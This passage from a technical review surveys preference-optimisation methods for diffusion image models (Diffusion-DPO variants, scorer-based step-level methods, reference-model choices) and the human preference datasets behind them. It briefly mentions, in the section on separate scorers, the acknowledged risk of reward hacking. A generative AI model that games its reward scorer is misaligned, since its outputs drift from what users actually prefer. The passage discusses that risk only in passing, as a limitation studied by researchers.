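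This scorer also learns from pairs of equally noisy images that keep their original label. To make that label more likely to remain correct, the training data include only about 169,000 of 512,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs. In these, the winner at least equals the loser on two measures of fit to the caption and trails by at most half a point on the aesthetic score. The filter strongly affects which images score well. When the winner also had to match or beat the loser on aesthetics, the scorer gave too much weight to appearance and too little to the caption. Letting the winner trail by a full point had the opposite effect.

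With this scorer, the noisiest steps were the most useful. Training only on levels 750 to 950 produced about 87% of the PickScore gain from training on all levels, while training only on levels 0 to 200 produced none. SPO follows nearly the same procedure but got worse when it included the noisiest steps, so its scorer is probably the cause.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, also keep the label constant, but they reduce confidence in it as noise increases. They model the judgement of each picture as a score plus a random error with variance 2σₜ² + 0.01, where σₜ is the noise strength. For a score gap of 0.2, the modelled preference is 0.92 between clean pictures, 0.58 at σₜ = 0.5 and 0.54 at σₜ = 1. This suits pairs in which noise hides the deciding detail, but it cannot represent a preference that reverses, because the picture with the higher score always has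 a probability above 0.5 of being preferred. Liu, Yang and colleagues intend the scorer mainly for finished pictures.

### The price of a separate scorer

SPO, TailorPO and LPO are not reward-free, because a separate network scores candidates throughout training. In return, the policy learns from its own current outputs, with a judgement made for the step in question. Training can also be much faster. The LPO paper reports these totals in hours on an A100 graphics processor, including the time to train the scorer:

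| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 240 | 2,560 |
| SPO | 80 | 234 |
| LPO | 23 | 92 |

Liang and colleagues give higher figures for Diffusion-DPO, 384 and 4,800 hours, so the ratios are rough. Some of the saving may also come from SPO training only a small set of added weights, rather than from judging individual steps.

The main drawback is that the policy learns from human choices only through the scorer, so it can pick up the scorer's biases, as the effect of the filters on LPO illustrates. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of reward hacking. A scorer may also be harder to reuse with other models than a set of labelled pictures. The latent reward model built from Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved Stable Diffusion 2.1, which compresses pictures in the same way, but training with it made SDXL, which compresses them differently, worse at following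 captions.

### Weighting the noise levels

Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, use no scorer, so their method stays reward-free. They apply the pair's original label at every noise level and change only how much each level counts.

The implicit reward, measured on 500 pairs in each of ten noise ranges, was smaller at high noise levels. This is probably because the picture is almost entirely noise at those levels, so the noise is easy to estimate and the policy has little room to improve on the reference. The loss then gives only a weak signal about layout.

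Kang and colleagues compensate by training on high noise levels more often and by multiplying β by

λ(t) = 1 + α × N(t)

where N(t) is a normalised measure of noise relative to signal, and α is 1 or 2. The multiplier is therefore largest at the noisiest levels. They avoid very small multipliers at low noise levels because β also holds the policy to the reference, and a weak hold there can ruin the model.

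This weighting helps in the cat and dog example because the preferred image has the better layout, and the weighting makes layout count for more. If the preferred image had the worse layout and won on detail, the same weighting would push the model harder towards the worse layout.

The evidence for the weighting is modest. Training more often on high noise levels, with no other change, lowered the average win rate against the original model. Most of the full method's gain came from periodically updating the reference model, which is a separate change. Adding the β multiplier to these two changes gave a small further gain, but no experiment tested the multiplier alone.

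### Opposite preferences with and without the caption

Constant preference also extends to both of the predictions in classifier-free guidance:

guided = blank + ω × (captioned − blank)

One network makes predictions both with and without the caption, because training blanks out the caption in a random share of examples. Tee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diffusion Negative Preference Optimization Made Simple* that methods such as Diffusion-DPO often train both predictions towards the preferred image. This does little to increase the difference between them, which guidance amplifies.

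Suppose the guidance weight ω is 7.5. If training moves both predictions by an amount d, the guided prediction also moves by d. If training moves the captioned prediction by d and the blank one by −d, the guided prediction moves by −d + 7.5 × 2d = 14d. It would move by 7.5d if the blank prediction were unchanged, so about half of the effect comes from not training the blank prediction towards the winner.

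An earlier method, Diff-NPO, trains a second model on pairs with winner and loser swapped and uses it for the prediction with a blank caption. This doubles the memory and computation, and the two models' weights must be blended to keep their predictions compatible, which weakens the contrast between them. Tee and colleagues' method, Diff-SNPO, uses one network and swaps winner and loser only when the caption is blank. It is reward-free because it has no step-level judge, but it applies the pair's label, original or swapped, at every noise level, so the conflict between layout and detail remains.

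In its simplest form, the swap made pictures increasingly blurry during training. Tee and colleagues attribute this to opposing updates to shared weights, combined with DPO's tendency to lower the winner's probability along with the loser's. Their remedy replaces the policy's probability for the loser with a mixture:

π_mix = λπ + (1 − λ)π_ref

Here λ is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. The ratio π_mix/π_ref cannot fall below 1 − λ, however improbable the policy makes the loser. With λ = 0.5, lowering the loser's probability can therefore add at most 0.69β to the margin, and any further increase must come from raising the winner's probability. In Tee and colleagues' runs, the winner's estimated probability relative to the reference then rose steadily, and the blurring disappeared.

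## Why a wider gap between two images can make both worse

For each pair and noise level, the Diffusion-DPO loss depends only on the change in the winner's denoising error relative to the reference, minus the same change for the loser. Very different policies can produce the same value. The table compares the policy in the earlier worked example with one that has become worse at denoising both images.

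| | Winner improves | Both get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Winner: reference error | 0.1002 | 0.1002 |
| Winner: policy error | 0.1000 | 0.1007 |
| Winner: change | −0.0002 | +0.0005 |
| Loser: reference error | 0.1200 | 0.1200 |
| Loser: policy error | 0.1201 | 0.1208 |
| Loser: change | +0.0001 | +0.0008 |
| Winner's change minus loser's | −0.0003 | −0.0003 |

With B = 2,500, the modelled preference is 0.679 and the loss is 0.387 in both columns, even though the policy on the right reconstructs the preferred picture less accurately than it did before training. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so any deterioration that the two pictures share cancels. The same property made DPO possible by cancelling Z(c).

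An equal loss doesn't by itself push a policy into the right-hand column, but the terms that lower the winner's error and raise the loser's change the same network weights. The loser's error can also change more, because it can rise without limit, while the winner's can only fall to a minimum above zero. No network can recover the noise exactly from a noisy picture, and a pretrained model is probably already close to that minimum. The gradient of a squared error also grows with the error, so as the loser's error rises, its gradient grows relative to the winner's.

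### What happens to the two errors during training

In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) plotted both errors relative to the reference over 2,000 steps of fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5. The gap widened as intended, but both errors rose. In longer runs, two automatic preference scores climbed early and then levelled off or fell, and the pictures developed saturation and texture artefacts. The winner's error also drifted upwards under DMPO, a variant of Diffusion-DPO based on a different divergence. DSPO, the score-matching method, was less affected, and Fu and colleagues note that its loss gives the winner increasing weight during training.

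A rising error on the winner doesn't prove that the pictures are getting worse, because a policy that draws better pictures than either image in the pair could have a higher error on both. The artefacts are therefore more convincing evidence of harm than the rising error.

### Limiting the push on the loser

Diffusion-SDPO (the S stands for "safeguarded") reduces the loser's share of each update so that the winner's error shouldn't rise. Let G_w and G_l be the gradients of the winner's and the loser's error with respect to the network's weights, and let λ be the weight on the loser. Diffusion-DPO has λ = 1. (The logistic weight multiplies both gradients equally, so it doesn't affect the argument.) A step of size η changes the network's weights by

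−η(G_w − λG_l)

If the step is small enough to treat the error as a straight line, the winner's error changes by

−η(‖G_w‖² − λ G_w·G_l)

Here ‖G_w‖² is the squared length of the winner's gradient. The inner product G_w·G_l is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. If it is zero or negative, raising the loser's error does the winner no harm, whatever the value of λ. If it is positive, the winner's error stays level or falls only when

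λ ≤ ‖G_w‖² / (G_w·G_l)

Suppose the network has only two weights, with G_w = (1, 0) and G_l = (2, 1). The inner product is 2 and the squared length of G_w is 1, so the bound is 0.5. The next table gives the changes in error, in multiples of η, for three values of λ.

| λ | Winner's error | Loser's error | Winner's change minus loser's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +3 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
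| 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.75 | +0.25 |

Diffusion-DPO widens the gap fastest and makes both images worse. At the bound, the winner gets neither better nor worse, and the gap still widens. With λ = 0.25, both images improve, but the loser improves more, so the policy moves towards preferring the loser. Protecting the winner too much can therefore cancel the preference training.

The exact bound is costly to compute because it needs a separate gradient for each picture, with one number for every weight in the network. In Fu and colleagues' test, it made training 72% slower and raised peak memory by 11%. They therefore use gradients with respect to the network's output instead. For a squared error, this gradient is simply the predicted noise minus the true noise, which the training program has already computed. Writing g_w and g_l for these vectors, the weight becomes

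λ_safe = (1 − μ) × ‖g_w‖² / (g_w·g_l)

By the chain rule, the exact bound equals ‖g_w‖²/(g_w·g_l) multiplied by a factor ρ, which depends on how the network's weights affect its predictions for the two pictures. Diffusion-SDPO replaces ρ with a constant, 1 − μ, where the experimenter chooses μ between 0 and 1. It keeps λ_safe between 0 and 1, and sets it to 1 when g_w·g_l is zero or negative. This version adds about half a percent to the training time.

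With the safeguard, the winner's error dropped early and stayed low. The loser's error fell too, more slowly, so the gap still widened.

The output version loses this guarantee, however, because the winner's error can still rise if ρ is smaller than 1 − μ at some step. Fu and colleagues report that the exact and approximate weights changed in nearly the same way during training, but they used a different μ for each, so the match depends partly on tuning. They acknowledge that their stand-in for ρ can be noisy or biased, and that the straight-line approximation is less accurate where the error is strongly curved. The derivation also covers only one pair at a time, whereas each of their updates averages 2,048 pairs, and the gradient from one pair may raise the error on another pair's winner.

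Adjusting λ at every step may matter less than making it smaller. A constant λ produced roughly two thirds of the gain in preference scores over plain Diffusion-DPO. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Fu and colleagues set μ to 0.9, which cuts the estimated bound by nine tenths and brings the method close to supervised fine-tuning on the winning images alone. Supervised fine-tuning scored about as well on that model.

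On the larger SDXL, supervised fine-tuning scored below the original model on all five automatic measures, while Diffusion-SDPO improved on all five. One likely reason is that many of the training pictures come from weaker models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, as Li, Xu and colleagues note. A low error on the winner means the policy has learned to imitate it, which helps little if the policy could already do better. Comparing the winner with the loser adds information about which direction is better, even when both pictures are poor.

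### Updates that fade too early

*Linear-DPO* is concerned with the size of the updates. Let D be the winner's change in error minus the loser's, so that D = −0.0003 in the opening example. In these terms, the weight on each pair in Diffusion-DPO is

B × σ(B × D)

Li, Xu and colleagues make three objections to this weight when B is around 2,500. First, it varies sharply between pairs, which they say requires gradient clipping and the tiny learning rates mentioned earlier. Second, B controls both the size of the updates and how quickly they fade, so an experimenter cannot adjust one without the other. Third, the updates fade too early. A language model can stop learning from a pair once it clearly prefers the winner, but they argue that image training needs many small updates to keep refining detail. They call this early fading "pseudo-convergence" because training appears to have finished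 when the updates have only become small.

Linear-DPO removes the B in front and replaces the sigmoid with a straight line:

weight = 0.5 + 0.2 × B × D, kept between a small floor and 1

The best floor in their tests was 0.01. The table gives the weights for B = 2,500.

| D | Diffusion-DPO | Diffusion-DPO without the leading B | Linear-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.001 | 2,310 | 0.924 | 1 |
| 0 | 1,250 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
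| −0.0003 | 802 | 0.321 | 0.35 |
| −0.001 | 190 | 0.076 | 0.01 |
| −0.002 | 17 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| −0.004 | 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

The Diffusion-DPO weight fades quickly. If the errors are around 0.1, the weight falls to about 1% of its starting value by the time D reaches −0.002, which is only 2% of the error.

But the straight line does not obviously keep the weight up for longer than the sigmoid does. For the same B, it gives less weight than the sigmoid when B × D is between about −1.8 and −4.6. At D = −0.001, Linear-DPO gives the pair about an eighth of the weight that the sigmoid would. Only the floor keeps well-separated pairs in training, so the floor probably matters more than the line. However, Li, Xu and colleagues found that larger floors led to over-optimisation and lower scores.

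The constant factor of 2,500 also does not fully explain the tiny learning rates. Kang and colleagues trained Diffusion-DPO with AdamW, which mostly cancels a constant factor because it divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, and they still used a learning rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. When they raised the rate fivefold in one test, the model collapsed, and its average win rate against the original model fell from 69% to 24%. The variation in weight between pairs may be part of the reason such small rates are needed.

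Linear-DPO also does not solve the problem that widening the gap can make both images worse. Like the sigmoid, its weight multiplies the winner's and the loser's gradients equally, so it does not change the direction of the update from a given pair. If that direction raises both errors, the updates keep raising them because the weight never reaches zero. In principle, Linear-DPO could be combined with the safeguard from Diffusion-SDPO, which changes only the balance between the two gradients.

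### Frozen, moving or absent reference models

The reference model contributes only two constants to each pair's loss, its errors on the winner and the loser, so it affects training only by changing that pair's weight.

A frozen reference limits how far the policy can drift, because the weight on a pair shrinks as the gap grows. But this also stops the policy from learning from pairs that may still be useful. Li, Xu and colleagues argue that a fixed reference limits further improvement once the policy is much better than the reference. A frozen reference also doesn't prevent both errors from rising together. The two columns of the opening table have the same reference and weight.

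Copying the policy into the reference removes the restraint that a small weight places on training. If D has reached −0.002, the weight is 17. Immediately after the copy, the policy and reference are identical, so D is zero and the weight returns to 1,250. Kang and colleagues tried this every 32, 64 or 128 steps, following TR-DPO, a method for language models. Their aim, which they call exploration, was to let the policy move further from its starting point. Without a further restriction, the model lost its ability to produce plausible pictures, and more frequent copying made the damage worse. They attribute this to the damaged policy being copied into the reference, which then fails to restrain the next round of training.

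To remedy this, they check how far the reference has moved from the original model, which they estimate from the difference between the two models' denoising errors on a small sample of winners. Once the difference passes a threshold, they freeze the reference permanently, but the policy can still move further. This adds a rough check on absolute error, which the DPO loss lacks. However, the check uses the size of the difference and not its direction, so it also freezes the reference after a large improvement. Resetting the reference to the original model at the threshold, instead of freezing it, gave almost no gain over Diffusion-DPO. Reducing β from 5,000 to 1,000 also gave almost no gain.

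Kang and colleagues also tested whether the trained models had learned the preferences by counting how often the winner had the higher implicit reward on 5,000 unseen pairs. The figure was 48% for Diffusion-DPO, which is no better than guessing, and 60% for their full method. A single noisy measurement would bring any model closer to 50%, so the test may partly explain the low figure. Still, a growing margin on the training pairs is weak evidence that a model can rank new pairs.

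Linear-DPO moves the reference gradually. After every update, it sets

new reference weights = γ × old reference weights + (1 − γ) × policy weights

This is an exponential moving average. With γ = 0.995, the best value tested, the reference reflects roughly the last 200 updates. With γ at 0.9 or 0.99, it follows the policy much more closely, and the results were worse than with a frozen reference. This fits the damage that Kang and colleagues saw from frequent copying. A moving average avoids sudden jumps in the weight on each pair, but Linear-DPO doesn't check how far the reference has moved from the original model, so if the policy slowly deteriorates, the reference does too.

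Margin-aware preference optimization (MaPO), which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains without a reference model. According to Li, Xu and colleagues, this is meant to avoid the mismatch that arises when the reference model and the preference data differ in distribution. In the tests for *Diffusion-SDPO*, MaPO took 11% less time per training step than Diffusion-DPO and used 6% less memory.

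The drawback of removing the reference model is losing a baseline. Some images are harder to denoise than others, regardless of their quality. In the opening example, the loser's error is 0.0198 higher than the winner's before any training, which is 66 times the 0.0003 change that training produced. Subtracting the reference model's errors removes this difference, so a method without a reference has to handle it another way. Fu and colleagues write that MaPO gives the winner a fixed weight, and that removing the reference makes absolute error harder to calibrate.

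### Applying the preference while sampling

In *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) keep the original model and apply the preference during generation. They begin with a small experiment on points in a plane that form eight clusters, four preferred and four rejected. A small diffusion model fine-tuned with Diffusion-DPO did not match the ideal distribution, and with longer training it overfitted and lost some of the preferred clusters.

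Their Preference-Guided Diffusion (PGD) treats the original model's prediction as the blank prediction in classifier-free guidance and the DPO-trained model's prediction as the captioned one. At each sampling step, it uses

original + w × (DPO-trained − original)

A guidance weight w above 1 amplifies the changes made by training, so the trained model needs to differ only slightly from the original. If the original predicts 1.00 for one value in the image and the trained model predicts 1.02, a weight of 5 gives 1.10. The user can also reduce w later without retraining.

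A second version, contrastive PGD, doesn't use the DPO loss. It trains one copy of the model on the winners and another on the losers, both with the ordinary denoising loss, and samples with

original + w × (winner model − loser model)

Training aims only to reduce each copy's error, so it cannot raise the winner's error as a side effect of raising the loser's. The subtraction happens only during sampling. Jiang and colleagues also relate the method to the fading weights in DPO. If the winner and loser terms have separate network parameters, removing the DPO weight from each pair's gradient leaves these two ordinary training objectives, and pairs that the model already ranks correctly still contribute to training.

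Contrastive PGD cancels changes shared by the winner and loser models, but plain PGD does not. Suppose training moves both models' predictions by d, perhaps because all the pictures in the dataset have a similar style, and also moves the winner model's by +p and the loser model's by −p. Contrastive PGD adds w × [(d + p) − (d − p)], which is 2wp, so d cancels. In plain PGD, a DPO-trained model that has moved by d + p contributes w × (d + p), so the sampler amplifies any shared damage along with the preference. Plain PGD therefore depends much more on gentle initial training.

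Moving the contrast to sampling still leaves the danger of pushing too far. On SDXL, scores rose until the weight w reached about 6 and then fell, and very large weights produced chaotic pictures. Models with fewer training steps degraded less. PGD also doubles generation time because it runs two models, and the contrastive version runs three. Jiang and colleagues trained a single model to reproduce the combined predictions of contrastive PGD, which removes the extra computation during generation but requires another round of training.

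### Likelihood displacement in language models

Language models trained with DPO have a similar problem, called likelihood displacement, in which the winner's probability falls while the margin grows. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports it in Llama 3-8B, where the average log probability of both winners and losers fell, even on test data. The paper attributes this largely to pairs that are too similar. In one example, the two answers differ by little more than a phrase identifying the main character, and in another both answers are the single word "Female". Lowering the loser's probability then also lowers the winner's, because their wording is almost the same.

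The algebra matches the bound in *Diffusion-SDPO*. In 71.4% of test pairs, the gradients of the winner's and loser's log probabilities had a positive inner product, so for those pairs, pushing the loser's probability down less strongly helps the winner's. DPO-Shift multiplies the loser's implicit reward by a factor between 0 and 1. A smaller factor raises the winner's probability but reduces the margin, and Yang, Jiang and colleagues recommend a factor close to 1.

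Similar pairs may not be the only cause. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) show in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the DPO loss also follows from a flawed objective, in which the penalty for leaving the reference applies only to answers in the dataset. If training multiplies an answer's probability by t, that answer's contribution to the penalty is proportional to t log t. This is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, rather than at t = 1, where the probability is unchanged. If some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in it, the best policy under this objective cuts every answer in the data, winners included, to at most 37% of its original probability. Pipano and colleagues replace the penalty with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. In the resulting loss, β is divided by t, so the effective β doubles when an answer's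 probability halves.

When a language model makes both the winner and the loser less likely, some other answers must become more likely, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one. Those answers may be good or bad. A diffusion model, however, can become worse at denoising every picture at once, because denoising errors have no fixed total. The error gives only a lower bound on a picture's log probability, and these bounds can all fall together even though the probabilities cannot. A higher error on the winner therefore doesn't prove that its probability has fallen, and the 37% limit, which concerns exact probabilities, has no direct counterpart in Diffusion-DPO.

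A language model that has become less likely to produce either the preferred or the rejected answer may still write a fluent third one. But a diffusion sampler builds the picture from the same predictions whose error has risen, and the mistakes can accumulate over dozens of steps. This is consistent with the saturation and texture artefacts in the long training runs.

Fixes designed for text models may only partly work for image models. Fu and colleagues adapted DPO-Positive, a language-model method that also protects the winner, to Stable Diffusion 1.5. It scored better than Diffusion-DPO but worse than Diffusion-SDPO, even with a constant λ. They had to write the image version themselves, so the result is only modest evidence against DPO-Positive.

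## Where image preferences come from

Diffusion-DPO trains on pairs of images labelled to show which is better, and most of the studies described so far take these labels from a few public datasets. A label may reflect anything from a single user's quick click to the shared opinion of a dozen trained annotators.

### How people make a preference pair

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices through a web application that generates pictures. The user writes a prompt, sees two pictures, and either picks one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the rejected picture with a new one, and the user chooses again, until they change the prompt. In a pilot, Kirstain and colleagues also tried four pictures at a time, and two without the option of a tie. Users were more engaged and raters agreed more when there were two pictures and a tie was allowed.

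Because only the loser is replaced, consecutive pairs share a picture. If picture A beats B and C, then loses to D, it appears in three pairs. A dataset built this way therefore contains fewer than two independent pictures per pair.

The DPO loss requires a winner in each pair, so it cannot use ties directly. Kirstain and colleagues included ties when training the PickScore scorer by giving each picture in a tied pair a target probability of 0.5.

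*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) describes the Human Preference Dataset v2 (HPD v2). Paid annotators ranked four pictures from different sources for the same prompt, weighing attractiveness against fit to the prompt. Each ranking contains six pairs, so 107,515 rankings gave 645,090 pairs. Only one person ranked each set of four in the training data, so it can't show where people disagree. In the much smaller test set, ten people judged each set.

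In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) went back to showing two pictures at a time for the HPD v3 dataset, but had 9 to 19 annotators judge each pair. They set a 90% agreement threshold for the dataset and trained their scorer on annotated pairs with agreement above 95%.

### Size, sources and known faults

| Dataset | Comparisons | Sources of the pictures | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic v1 | 583,747 | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, SDXL variants | The users who wrote the prompts |
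| Pick-a-Pic v2 | 851,293 | The same models | The users who wrote the prompts |
| ImageReward's data | 136,892 | DiffusionDB, a collection of users' prompts and generated pictures | Paid annotators |
| HPD v2 | 798,090 | Nine models and ordinary photographs | 57 contractors |
| HPD v3 | 1.17 million | 16 models and high-quality photographs | Trained annotators and Midjourney users |

*FestDPO* (2026) gives the figure for Pick-a-Pic v2, but Kirstain and colleagues say it has more than a million examples. The smaller count in *FestDPO* probably leaves out ties.

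Kirstain and colleagues recruited users for Pick-a-Pic through social media, made them log in, and banned those who judged unreasonably fast. They acknowledge that some careless choices and sexual content remain. Repeated prompts are a less obvious problem. Wu and colleagues found that prompts occurring more than 50 times make up only 4.7% of the distinct prompts in the dataset but 34.9% of its examples. Kirstain and colleagues gave frequent prompts less weight when they trained PickScore. The standard Diffusion-DPO loss has no such correction, so a few popular prompts can strongly influence the policy.

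The two pictures in a Pick-a-Pic pair may also come from different models or have different guidance weights. Users usually preferred pictures made with a weight of 9 to those made with a weight of 3. A policy trained on these pairs may therefore partly learn the look of strong guidance, which a user could get by raising the guidance weight.

ImageReward's data cover 8,878 prompts, according to Kirstain and colleagues, who describe the judges as crowd workers following set criteria. Wu and colleagues list the same judges as experts. They use that word for their own annotators too, but elsewhere describe them as average people without training in art. (Their abstract also counts 433,760 pairs of images in HPD v2. The group sizes add up to 433,760 single images.)

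Most prompts in HPD v2 come from DiffusionDB, where 15.0% of prompts mention the artist Greg Rutkowski and 28.5% contain the word "artstation", an art website. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite these prompts as plain sentences with fewer style words. This removes contradictions that would confuse annotators, but they then judge images against prompts that no user wrote.

Even with the original prompt, an outsider doesn't know what its author had in mind. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict the choices of Pick-a-Pic users. They scored 68.0%, against 56.8% for random guessing, which is only about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score. (A prediction earns half a point if either it or the true label is a tie, but not both.) Kirstain et al. take this as an argument for letting the prompt's author judge. The score may also be low because many of the users'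 choices were nearly random.

HPD v3 combines new pictures for the HPD v2 prompts, pictures generated from captions of 57,759 selected photographs, and 331,955 pictures from the image service Midjourney. To qualify, annotators had to match professional artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. The labels for the Midjourney pictures instead come from choices that individual users made on Discord.

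Ma and colleagues report an average annotator agreement of 76.5% for HPD v3, compared with 59.9% for HPD v2, and conclude that the newer dataset is better constructed. Part of the rise may come from easier comparisons, because HPD v3 covers a wider range of image quality. In the HPD v2 test set, annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when they compared Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the much weaker GLIDE, but only 65.2% of the time when they compared it with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

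### Old pictures and new models

These datasets stay in use for years. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (May 2026) trains on Pick-a-Pic v1, and *FestDPO* (September 2026) uses v2. The pictures in both versions come from models available in 2023.

The judgements don't go out of date, since a well-drawn hand is still better than a mangled one. But a picture that won in 2023 may be worse than what the policy now produces. The comparison with the loser can still be useful, but it provides little information about the mistakes a newer model makes, because those mistakes may not appear in either picture.

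Pairs generated by the current policy avoid this mismatch. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe the choice between current and older outputs as a trade-off between relevance and efficient collection. A new dataset can also record information that older ones discarded, such as the starting noise that Lu and colleagues need for PNAPO.

Human labels for new pairs are likely to get more expensive as models improve, because people agree less often about pictures of similar quality. If two random annotators agree 65.2% of the time, and opinion splits in the same proportion on every pair, that split is about 78 to 22. A label from one annotator then goes against the majority 22% of the time. A majority vote of nine annotators reduces this to about 3%, but each label then requires nine judgements.

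### Letting a scorer choose

A scoring model can label new pairs at almost no cost. In PNAPO, HPSv2.1 was used to rank two new pictures for each prompt. HG-DPO generates a larger pool for each prompt and pairs the highest-scoring picture with the lowest-scoring one. If the scores are used only to order the pictures, the method is still reward-free, but the policy learns human preferences indirectly, through the scorer. A scorer trained on old datasets may also miss faults that the older pictures didn't have.

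The choice of scorer changes what the policy learns. In *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with preferences from five scorers. Training with the aesthetic scorer produced the highest aesthetic score but the worst match to the captions. Images matched their captions slightly better after training with PickScore than with CLIP, even though CLIP was used to measure the match. For three of the five scorers, including PickScore, the model trained with that scorer also scored highest on it, so testing a method with the scorer used in training can overstate its quality.

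### Making a worse picture on purpose

A program can make a preference pair by damaging a good picture, and no one has to choose the winner because the original is known to be better. *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to teach models about hands, faces and limbs. Two ordinary pictures of a person differ in pose, background and lighting as well as anatomy, so a preference for one of them is weak evidence about the quality of its fingers.

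The method ASAP extracts a person's pose from a photograph as a skeleton. The image model FLUX, with an added pose control, then generates a new picture from the skeleton and a caption. Annotators discard pictures with implausible anatomy, and each one they keep becomes the preferred image in a preference pair.

The losing image in each pair is made from the same picture as the winner. A program either masks a region such as a hand, which an image model repaints with a deliberate error, or distorts the skeleton and generates the picture again. Eleven annotators then checked about 25,000 candidate pairs and kept the 10,652 that had a sound winner, an obvious anatomical error in the loser, and little change elsewhere. On a similarity measure where 1 means identical, the two pictures scored 0.98 outside the mask and 0.53 inside it.

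Li and colleagues compared four ways of making pairs, using the same prompts, number of pairs and plain DPO loss for each to isolate the effect of the kind of pair. The table gives the share of generated pictures with an anatomical error, as judged by Gemini-3-Pro, which agreed with human judges in 82% of cases.

| Pairs used in training | FLUX.1-dev | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.7% | 87.3% |
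| Two independent pictures, ranked | 41.5% | 82.3% |
| Highest and lowest score from a larger pool | 37.1% | 80.4% |
| Real photograph and damaged copy | 35.6% | 78.3% |
| Generated picture and damaged copy | 29.3% | 77.5% |

Training FLUX on ordinary ranked pairs barely reduced anatomical errors, while training it on generated pictures paired with damaged copies removed more than a quarter of them. On SDXL, these pairs were barely better than pairs made from damaged photographs, probably because the winners came from a FLUX model and so resembled what FLUX.1-dev already produces, not what SDXL does. The losers clearly contributed, because supervised fine-tuning on the winners alone left FLUX with errors in 39.1% of pictures.

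The close match within each pair can also reduce image quality. On FLUX, plain DPO with these pairs lowered four of five measures of overall quality. The Diffusion-DPO loss does not penalise deterioration that winner and loser share, and here they share almost the whole picture, so the loss does very little to prevent it from getting worse. Li and colleagues state that plain DPO consistently degrades quality, but on SDXL all five measures rose slightly above the original model's scores.

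To protect quality, ASAP gives the masked region 11 times the weight of the rest and replaces the logistic loss with

(gap − τ)²

Here the gap is how much more the policy has improved on the winner than on the loser, and τ is a small target for that gap. Once the gap reaches τ, widening it further increases the loss. With both changes, FLUX made anatomical errors in 28.9% of pictures, compared with 29.3% with plain DPO, and its main quality score rose slightly above the original model's.

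ASAP is reward-free, and no reward model labels its pairs either. People check the pairs, but the editing program determines which picture is the loser. This works only for faults that someone has anticipated and knows how to produce.

### Single labels and the model's own pictures

Diffusion-KTO drops the pair altogether. It adapts Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method for language models that needs only a label of good or bad for each output. As Lu and colleagues put it, the method models human utility instead of maximising the likelihood of preferences. The utility function has an S shape. Let u be a picture's implicit reward minus a baseline. Training maximises the average of

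σ(u) for a good picture, and σ(−u) for a bad one

For a good picture, the strength of the update is proportional to σ(u) × (1 − σ(u)). This is 0.25 when u is zero and falls to about 0.01 when σ(u) is 0.01 or 0.99. The corresponding factor in DPO is 1 − σ(margin), which is still 0.99 when the winner's probability under the policy is only 0.01. Diffusion-KTO therefore learns little from examples that contradict what the policy has learned, which helps when the label is wrong but wastes useful examples when the policy is wrong.

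Single labels let developers use feedback such as a thumbs-up on one picture, and *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) credits Diffusion-KTO with making better use of unpaired data. But single labels remove a useful control, because the term with Z(c) cancels only within a pair. A shared baseline cannot fully correct for some prompts being harder than others. If Pick-a-Pic pairs are split into single labels, a picture that wins one comparison and loses another also counts as both good and bad.

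Training can also take longer. Lu and colleagues put the training time for Stable Diffusion 1.5 at about 1,056 A800 GPU hours with Diffusion-KTO, compared with 205 with Diffusion-DPO. Diffusion-KTO doesn't use a reward model during training, and if people supply the labels, it doesn't need one at any stage.

SPIN-Diffusion builds its preference pairs without anyone comparing pictures. The winner is a picture from a dataset, and the loser is one that the current model generates for the same prompt. After each round of training, the updated model generates new losers. Once the model's pictures look like those in the dataset, the pairs no longer push training in a consistent direction, so the dataset limits quality. If the model's pictures are already better than the dataset's, the worse picture is labelled the winner. The method is reward-free in the strictest sense, since human preference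 enters only through the choice of dataset.

### Mistakes and differences in taste

Suppose 100 people compare a photograph-like picture with a watercolour, and 70 choose the first. The other 30 may have clicked the wrong button, or they may really prefer the watercolour. The labels are the same in both cases. Training should ignore the 30 labels if they are errors, but if they are real preferences, no single answer will satisfy everyone.

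One person may also prefer one picture for its aesthetics and the other for its detail or fit to the prompt. Liu, Li and colleagues point out that a single overall label hides such conflicts, as in the earlier picture of the cat with the merged leg. Their method, Semi-DPO, first trains on pairs in which one picture is better on all these qualities, and treats the rest as unlabelled. This deals with conflicts within one person's judgement, but two people can still disagree about a pair in which one picture is better on every measured quality.

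SmPO-Diffusion, the method that Lu and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to represent variation between people. PickScore scores both pictures in a pair, and the higher score determines the winner. The method rescales the scores so that the whole dataset spans a range of 1, and converts the gap between the two pictures into a soft label, σ(gap). An equal pair gets 0.5 and the widest possible gap gets 0.73. In the loss, the soft label becomes a multiplier on β:

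multiplier = γ × (2σ(gap) − 1), with γ = 10

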